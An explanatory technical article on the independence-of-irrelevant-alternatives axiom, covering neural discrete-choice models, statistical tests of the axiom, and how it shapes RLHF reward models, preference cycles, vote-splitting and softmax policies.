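| Model | Can rivals affect a score? | London trips | Expedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | No | 0.864 | 2.624 |
| TasteNet | No | 0.700 | 2.578 |
| RUMnet | No | 0.683 | 2.578 |
| FateNet | Yes | 0.677 | 2.552 |
| TCNet | Yes | 0.649 | 2.534 |
| DeepHalo | Yes | 0.643 | 2.526 |

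RUMnet, the network in *Representing Random Utility Choice Models with Neural Networks* (2022), averages over simulated customers with different tastes, each of whom scores every option independently of the others. It achieves about 80% of DeepHalo's improvement over logit on the London trips and about half on Expedia, so much of the benefit of neural networks here comes from scoring each option better. The London trips seem to offer the same four modes every time, with only their times and costs changing, so they provide little evidence about the effect of adding or removing an option.

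### Pooling people with different tastes

Zhang and colleagues illustrate DeepHalo's estimates with an invented soft-drink market. When only Coke and 7-Up are on sale, each gets 50% of the market. When Pepsi is added, Pepsi gets 49%, Coke 1% and 7-Up 50%. The fitted network correctly estimates that Pepsi lowers Coke's score relative to 7-Up's.

But buyers whose scores never change could produce the same market shares. Suppose half of them strongly prefer colas, half strongly prefer the alternatives, and those who buy a cola pick Pepsi over Coke 98% of the time. Pepsi then takes nearly all of Coke's buyers and none of 7-Up's. The estimated effect describes only the pooled shares, not a change in anyone's opinion of Coke.

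An example from Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, has two groups of equal size that each obey IIA:

| | Shares of a, b, c | Odds, a to b | Shares of a, b, d | Odds, a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40%, 60%, 0% | 0.67 | 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.67 |
| Group 2 | 9%, 1%, 90% | 9 | 90%, 10%, 0% | 9 |
| Pooled | 24.5%, 30.5%, 45% | 0.80 | 55%, 20%, 25% | 2.75 |

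As with averaging over reasoning paths, the pooled odds shift because the third option takes a larger share of one group than of the other. Option *c* takes 90% of Group 2 and none of Group 1, while *d* takes half of Group 1 and none of Group 2. A network that scores each option alone can't fit the pooled row, but it can fit both groups perfectly if its input includes each person's group.

Pooling alone can't violate regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises another option's share. The violations of regularity in the San Francisco data therefore seem to prove that the options affect one another.

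Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, show how that inference can fail. In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who pick a dog over a cat 25% of the time, and the rest are dog people, who do so 75% of the time. Nobody picks a fish, but a fish is offered to a quarter of cat people and three quarters of dog people. Among those offered only a cat and a dog, the two types are equally common, so 50% pick the dog. Among those also offered a fish, 90% are dog people, so 70% pick the dog. Offering a fish therefore appears to make people more likely to pick the dog, although it doesn't affect anyone's choice.

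Tomlinson and colleagues prove that people who each obey IIA can generate any choice probabilities if their tastes influence which options they see. They also reanalysed the San Francisco surveys, in which the option set is whatever transport the respondent has available. Single-rival effects improved the fit significantly, but not once the model included the respondents' characteristics. This doesn't prove that there are no real effects, but DeepHalo had no information about the respondents in these surveys, so its gain over logit may come largely from using the available transport as a proxy for their characteristics. On Expedia, the effects remained significant after similar controls, so the case for real interaction is stronger there.

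### Testing the axiom in choice data

Corrêa and colleagues removed this confounding in two online surveys by assigning option sets at random. They showed people a picture of a target food and asked which of three or four others was most similar to it, so IIA applies separately to each target food.

Their goodness-of-fit test finds the fixed scores that best explain all the answers about one target, then measures how far the actual counts are from the expected ones:

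$$D=\sum\frac{(\text{expected}-\text{actual})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

Suppose 100 people choose from {a, b, c} and split 30, 50 and 20, and another 100 choose from {a, b, d} and split 50, 30 and 20. Fixed scores can match the counts for *c* and *d* exactly, but the ratio of *a* to *b* must be the same in both questions. The best-fitting ratio is 1 to 1, which gives an expected count of 40 for each of *a* and *b* in both questions. Each of the four observed counts differs from this by 10, so $D$ = 4 × 10²/40 = 10. If IIA held, a value at least this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Summing $D$ over all targets gives a single test for the whole survey.

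The Bayesian version, a *posterior predictive check*, repeatedly draws a set of scores that is plausible given the answers, instead of using only the best set. Each round simulates a new survey from the drawn scores and calculates $D$ for both the simulated and the real answers. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the simulated survey fits at least as badly as the real one.

In one survey, the researchers designed pairs of questions to provoke violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, people chose kiwi more often when the third option was strawberry, and raspberry more often when it was pear. The other survey used randomly chosen foods.

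| | Designed questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| p-value, goodness of fit | 0.000015 | 0.00002 |
| p-value, posterior predictive check | 0.041 | 0.0056 |
| Typical size of scores, σ | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Typical disturbance per question, σₚ | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Both tests reject IIA in both surveys. To measure the size of the violation, Corrêa and colleagues added a random disturbance to every score in every question and estimated its standard deviation, σₚ. A σₚ of 0.21 means that the log-odds between two foods typically differ by 0.42 nats from one question to another. In data simulated to obey IIA, the estimate was only about 0.05. Relative to the scores, the disturbance was as large in the random questions as in the designed ones. This is some evidence against the view that IIA violations appear mainly when researchers look for them, which Breitmoser held about behavioural experiments.

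Corrêa and colleagues attribute the violations to the option sets, because a further test found the respondents fairly uniform. The test adds up how improbable each person's answers were given everyone's answers, then compares the most and least unusual people. It rejected uniformity at first (p = 0.03), but not after they removed one outlier (p = 0.27).

This test can miss relevant differences between respondents. If half of them always match foods by colour and half by shape, and each question offers one match of each kind, every answer has a probability of 50% and no one looks unusual. Adding a strawberry would still draw colour-matchers away from the raspberry without affecting those who chose the kiwi, much as in the survey. Asking the same people several versions of each question would separate the two explanations better.

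### How much data a test needs

In simulations, older tests of IIA that delete options, including the one by McFadden and Hausman, often rejected IIA in data that satisfied it, even in very large samples. They also often missed real violations. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) review these simulations in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*.

Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. A chooser could obey IIA everywhere except in one set of seventeen options, and a general test has to be able to catch that. Seshadri and Ugander prove that, for a violation of a given size, any test covering all subsets of $n$ options needs a number of choices that grows at least as fast as

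$$\frac{\sqrt{n2^n}}{(\log n)^{5/2}}$$

Apart from slowly changing factors, the requirement doubles with every two additional options. If the test covers only pairs, the lower bound grows only in proportion to $n$. These are worst cases, and an experimenter who suspects a particular decoy needs much less.

Reading probabilities directly from a network removes sampling noise but leaves just as many sets to check. Twenty options form more than a million sets of two or more, so a network that satisfies the axiom on a few hundred of them could still violate it on others.

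### Learning the axiom from data that obey it

A network whose scores depend on the option set can still satisfy IIA, so it might learn to do so from choices that satisfy the axiom. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2022) come closest to testing this in *Deep Learning for Choice Modeling*. They simulated choices from a logit model and trained two networks that take the whole option set as input. The table gives the networks' error on new choices among 20 products, where the true model scores 1.86 and random guessing scores 2.51.

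| Training choices | Logit | Gated-Assort-Net | Res-Assort-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 5,000 | 1.86 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 |

With enough data, both networks predicted as well as the true model. Because the axiom is built into logit, it did so with only 5,000 choices, when the networks were still slightly behind. But the built-in axiom made logit's predictions worse when the data broke it. In one such simulation, logit stayed at 1.71 however much data it had, while the networks reached 1.50 and 1.49 and the true model scored 1.42.

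A matching prediction error doesn't establish that the networks learned IIA. If a network halves the probability of an option that should get 1%, its average error rises by only 0.002, too little to show after rounding. But the log-odds of that option against all the others move by 0.7 nats, more than any added option typically moved Jev's log-odds. Cai and colleagues report the prediction error but not the odds, and a literature search in October 2026 found no experiment that trains a set-dependent network on such data and then measures its odds across option sets.

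Such an experiment should vary the option sets within one trained network, not compare networks trained on different options. Conway and Cohen (2023), in *Category biases arise from learning sets but not from choice sets*, found that these two kinds of change affect people differently. Participants learned to sort items into three categories, two of which were the same for everyone. Changing the third category they learned shifted their preference between the other two. When everyone had learned the same categories and only the available categories changed from trial to trial, participants did not violate IIA.

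## Reward models and policies trained on human comparisons

Developers also train chatbots on human choices, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a *reward model* to predict these comparisons by giving each response a score. They then train the language model, called the *policy*, to write responses with high scores. A reward model that scores each response independently of the others satisfies IIA whatever data it learns from. Human choices often violate IIA, and Xu, Dong and colleagues warned in their December 2023 preprint *RLHF and IIA* that training can then reward the response that fewer people want.

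### Scores that can't form a cycle

The standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, with scores $r(y)$ and $r(y')$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ is

$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}$$

This is Luce's formula for two options. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes $e^{r}$ as a response's latent strength. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable.

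IIA still restricts the model when every comparison has only two options, because each response keeps the same score across comparisons. If the model predicts that people prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, it must predict odds of 6 to 1 for A over C. The predicted preferences are also transitive, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Training can change the scores, but it can't make a response's score depend on the response it is compared with. Buchanan and Foster had to measure transitivity in their language models, whereas here it holds for any weights, as IIA does in Prism-1.

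A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three people. From most to least preferred, Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

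No set of scores reproduces these majorities. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that each two-thirds majority requires a score difference of ln 2, so the differences around the loop would have to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.1 nats. But differences between fixed scores always add up to zero around a loop. The best fit gives all three colours the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would for a group with no preferences.

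*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) states that a reward model can represent people's preferences if and only if majorities form no such cycle. "Represent" must mean predicting which response wins, since matching the percentages also requires the odds to multiply as above. Under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially as the number of responses grows. However, a single cycle among thousands of responses would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't establish how many comparisons a reward model gets wrong.

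Dong and colleagues also study the effect of letting a reward model tell more responses apart. Less information is lost from treating different responses as identical, but there are also more cycles. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A more detailed model can always assign the same scores as a coarser one, so cycles alone can't explain why the error rose with more detail. In those cases, the fitting procedure must have failed to find the best available scores.

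### Judges that compare responses directly

A judge that reads both responses together can represent a cycle, because its log-odds for one pair need not be consistent with those for any other pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites PairRM as an early example. Scoring ten responses separately takes only ten evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 45. The judge may also change its answer when the two responses swap places, unless its designers prevent this.

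The General Preference Model avoids most of this computation. It converts each response into a vector separately, then calculates the log-odds for each pair from their two vectors. In the simplest version, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds are proportional to the sine of the angle from the first point to the second. If red is at 0°, blue at 120° and green at 240°, and the multiplier is 0.8, the log-odds of red over blue, blue over green and green over red are all 0.8 × 0.87 = 0.69, which matches the two-thirds majority for each pair.

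Reducing each response to a single number and comparing those numbers guarantees transitivity, but processing the responses separately is not enough by itself.

The circle cannot represent a fourth colour, gold, that everyone prefers to the other three. Gold would have to lie less than half a turn behind each of them, which is impossible when they are spread evenly around the circle. Huang and colleagues prove that more dimensions help but that no fixed number is enough for every cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward to the circular part. If gold has a reward of 2 and the others have 0, gold beats each of them by at least 1.2 nats wherever it lies on the circle.

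On RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of several responses, the hybrid scored 57.6% with a small Gemma model and 71.0% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 55.9% and 70.1% for Bradley–Terry models. These gains are weak evidence that cycles matter in practice. Removing a constraint from another version of the Llama hybrid raised its score by 0.6 points, so differences of under a point may be noise. The hybrid's advantage on questions with several equally good answers, which the researchers emphasise, amounts to only one or two questions, because the published percentages are all multiples of 1/102.

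### The ideal policy under a penalty

Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy to earn a high average reward. They usually subtract a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, which is the language model as it was before this training. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes response $y$ to a given prompt, and let $\lambda$ be the weight of the penalty. The objective is

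$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\lambda\ln Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into $\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is a constant, and the second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Its odds between two responses are

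$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\;e^{(r(y)-r(y'))/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference model writes a short answer 30% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time, and the detailed answer's reward is higher by 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the ratio of detailed to short answers rises from 1/3 to about 2.5. With $\lambda=0.1$, it rises to more than 7,000.

For a given prompt, each response $y$ has a fixed strength $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, so the ideal policy satisfies IIA over sets of responses. If the prompt lists the options, adding one changes the prompt, which can change both the reference probabilities and the rewards.

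The formula describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Training starts from the reference model and takes a limited number of steps, using responses sampled from the policy. The same weights determine the probabilities of all responses, so a step that makes one response more probable also changes the probabilities of others. Researchers could check how close a policy is to the optimum by plotting, for pairs of responses, the change in log-odds from the reference model against the difference in reward. At the optimum, the points lie on a straight line with slope $1/\lambda$.

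*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the formula in reverse, treating $\lambda\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ as the reward of a response. It fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Since this reward is again one number per response, the preferences it implies are transitive for any weights. The policy is optimal for the implied reward by definition, but that reward may match people's preferences poorly.

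### When the wrong response gets the higher reward

Xu and colleagues argue that human choices between texts must violate IIA because almost any text has close paraphrases, which act like the red bus. If people choose among a chatbot's guesses at someone's favourite pet, adding "feline" to the options "dog" and "cat" shouldn't make them less likely to choose "dog", but a model with fixed scores predicts that it will.

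The same mismatch can distort training. In their numerical example, 60% of people prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another, and each person likes all responses of their preferred kind equally. The table shows the results with one or two responses of the majority's preferred kind.

| Responses offered | Shares of choices | Fitted reward of the minority's response, relative to the majority's |
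|---|---|---|
| One of each kind | 60%, 40% | −0.41 |
| Two of the majority's kind, one of the minority's | 30%, 30%, 40% | +0.29 |

With three responses, the majority splits its votes between two of them, and the reward model learns to score the minority's response highest. A policy trained to maximise this reward would write the response that 40% of people want.

The proof behind the example also shows why pairs are safer. If all scores were equal, the reward model would predict that people choose each kind in proportion to how often it appears in the list. In the three-response list, it would predict that people choose the majority's kind two thirds of the time. They actually choose it only 60% of the time, so fitting the data lowers that kind's score. In general, with one score per kind, the majority's kind gets the lower score whenever the fraction of people who prefer it is below its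 average share of the responses in lists that contain both kinds. In a pair with one response of each kind, that share is half, so the majority's kind can't get the lower score.

Longer lists don't have this protection. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the language model that wrote the lists produced the majority's kind 80% of the time. Their formula then gives these shares:

| Responses per list | Average share of the majority's kind in mixed lists |
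|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 78% |

A 60% majority ties when there are three responses and loses when there are four or more. The better the original model is at writing what most people want, the larger the majority has to be to avoid this error. The penalty for deviating from the reference model didn't prevent the failure because the objective multiplies the reward by the number of comparisons, so the penalty matters less as data accumulate.

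They also trained a real reward model, built from a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators and chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When trained on lists with one concise answer and three informative ones, its accuracy was below 50%.

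This result is expected, because three informative answers that share 70% get about 23% each, less than the concise answer's 30%. Under IIA, going from one informative answer to three would have reduced the concise answer's share from 30% to 12.5%. The paper's own illustration incorrectly has the concise share rising from 2/5 to 2/3 under IIA, when it would fall to 2/11. The experiment used one question and simulated annotators, and every long list had the same lopsided mix, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

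Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a list into several pairwise comparisons, though they warn that this may have other flaws. The most obvious conversion, counting the chosen response as beating each of the others, doesn't fix the problem in their example. A given majority response beats the minority response in 30% of lists and loses to it in 40%, so the fitted difference is still ln(4/3), or 0.29. The remaining 30% of people chose the other majority response, so the data don't show which of these two they prefer. Asking people to rank the whole list would provide that information.

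Some training methods fail even with pairwise comparisons. *Inclusive learning*, which uses the policy's log-probabilities as rewards, aims for a policy that produces each kind of response as often as people prefer it. Suppose there are 10 possible responses of the kind the majority prefers and 100 of the kind the minority prefers. With a 60% majority, training on pairwise data makes each majority response 1.5 times as probable as each minority response. But there are ten times as many minority responses, so the policy produces the majority's kind only 13% of the time instead of 60%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour longer answers, because there are more ways to phrase them.

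### Duplicates and correlated tastes

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) later showed that near-duplicate responses in the dataset can also distort the fitted rewards in ordinary pairwise training, where people see only two responses at a time. The standard method, with a small penalty on large rewards, ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others. In the example with Ana, Bob and Carla, the three colours tie. Adding a near copy of green puts blue first, because it beats two of its three rivals, and red last, because it loses to two of its three.

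If people's choices fitted the Bradley–Terry model, duplicate responses would make little difference to the rewards. To reduce their effect, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In a test on one prompt with language models as annotators, duplicates changed the rewards much less under this method than under the standard one.

Adding an option that isn't a duplicate can also reverse the order of the fitted rewards. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three people rank blue first, red second and green third. If the data compare only red and blue, blue gets the higher reward. When comparisons with green are added, red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons and blue wins 6 of its 10. Red's fitted reward is then about 0.3 higher than blue's, although 60% of people prefer blue to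 red. Green works like a decoy, since everyone prefers red to green but only three of the five prefer blue to green.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that RLHF violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, by which they mean Arrow's condition from voting theory. The fitted reward model still satisfies Luce's axiom, because its odds of red to blue are about 1.36 to 1 in every set of colours. The extra comparisons changed the scores during training, but adding green to a list after training does not change them.

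One proposal is to replace the reward with a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average in majority comparisons. For the five people, it always picks blue, with or without green. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it gives each colour one third when all three are available, but always picks red when only red and blue are. Adding green changes the odds of red to blue from infinite to 1 to 1, so a method that satisfies a voting version of the condition can violate Luce's axiom badly.

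Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, address the paraphrase problem more directly. In their model, the utilities of the responses follow a joint normal distribution, so people who like "cat" more than average can also like "feline" more than average. They prove that pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" have the same average utility, every pair splits evenly whether or not the utilities of "cat" and "feline" are correlated. Choices among all three do reveal the correlation, since people choose "dog" a third of the time if the utilities are independent and nearly half the time if each person values "cat" and "feline" almost equally.

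Their proof that choices from three options are sufficient qualifies Xu and colleagues' warning about longer lists, which cause harm only when the model fitted to them assumes IIA. Pairwise comparisons prevent vote-splitting in a model with fixed scores, but they omit the information needed to fit a better model. The correlated model still can't represent cycles, because the response with the higher average utility wins the majority in any pair. Neither this model nor the hybrid one can account for both cycles and similarity.

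### Deriving softmax from the axiom

Policies also choose between actions in games, robotics and other tasks where nobody compares responses. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, asks which principles would justify a softmax policy there. Each action $a$ has a value $q_a$, the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. The first part of the theorem uses two axioms:

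- The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values.
- An action with a higher value has a higher probability.

The first axiom is stronger than Luce's, which doesn't connect odds to values. Let $\psi(d)$ be the odds for an advantage of $d$. With three actions, the odds of $a$ to $c$ equal the odds of $a$ to $b$ times the odds of $b$ to $c$, so

$$\psi(d_1+d_2)=\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$$

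If an advantage of 1 gives odds of 3 to 1, an advantage of 2 must give 9 to 1. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, $\psi(d)=e^{\beta d}$ with $\beta>0$, which makes the policy a softmax of $\beta q_a$. With only two actions, no third action links the odds, so many other formulas also satisfy the axioms. Pitis notes that IIA alone therefore doesn't imply the Bradley–Terry form for pairwise comparisons in RLHF.

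Other common policies fail the axiom. An *ε-greedy* policy usually takes the best action but sometimes picks one at random. With two actions and a 10% chance of picking at random, it takes the better one 95% of the time, at odds of 19 to 1. If an even better third action is added, the first two are each taken 3.3% of the time, and the odds between them fall to 1 to 1.

The second part of the theorem concerns the value of having a choice. Pitis adds two axioms: improving an action never lowers the value of the whole set, and an action's probability depends only on how much value the set would lose without it. Together with standard assumptions about risk and planning, they imply that the value of a set of actions is

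$$V=\frac1\beta\ln\sum_a e^{\beta q_a}$$

This equals the average value of the chosen action plus a bonus for the policy's randomness, which many reinforcement learning methods also add to encourage exploration. With $\beta=1$, two actions worth 1 each are together worth 1.69. Pitis interprets the extra 0.69 as the value of being able to choose. This interpretation is hard to accept if the two actions are copies, since choosing between copies is worth nothing.

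Pitis recognises that similar actions are the main problem for IIA. If a language model chooses among eleven equally valued responses and ten are paraphrases of one another, softmax gives those ten a total of 91%. A penalty relative to a reference model can avoid this, because the formula then weights each response by its reference probability. If the reference model gives the ten paraphrases 50% in total and the eleventh response the other 50%, equal rewards leave that split unchanged. Pitis also suggests *nested logit*, which groups similar responses and chooses between groups first, and describes its use in RLHF as an open direction.

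### From the theorem to a trained policy

Pitis uses the axioms as requirements for how an agent should choose. He proves that a policy satisfies them only if it has the softmax form with fixed action values and $V$ has the matching formula. He doesn't prove that training produces such a policy, and his numerical comparison uses formulas with randomly drawn values instead of trained networks.

The gap is widest when the available actions are part of the network's input. Suppose an AI agent's prompt lists two tools, a search engine and a calculator, and a developer adds a web browser. The agent's logits for the first two tools can then change, as the logits for the drama and the comedy did when the cinema added the documentary.

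In the theorem, an action becomes unavailable when its value goes to minus infinity while the other values stay the same, which is also what masking a token does. Rewriting the prompt puts the agent in a different state, and the axioms don't require its odds in one state to match its odds in another. The agent's choices can therefore follow softmax in every state even if its odds change each time a developer edits the list of tools.

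Some of these changes are reasonable. An action's value includes what the agent can do afterwards, so if the browser is useful only after a search, adding it makes searching more valuable and should raise the odds of searching. A perfect softmax policy would change its odds for this reason, but a network might change them merely because the prompt is longer.

Pitis proposes a practical check of whether the log-odds between two actions change when other actions are added or removed. For an agent that reads its options, the check has to add and remove them in the prompt instead of masking them in the output. Using tasks that end after one action would rule out legitimate changes in future value as the cause of any shift in the log-odds.
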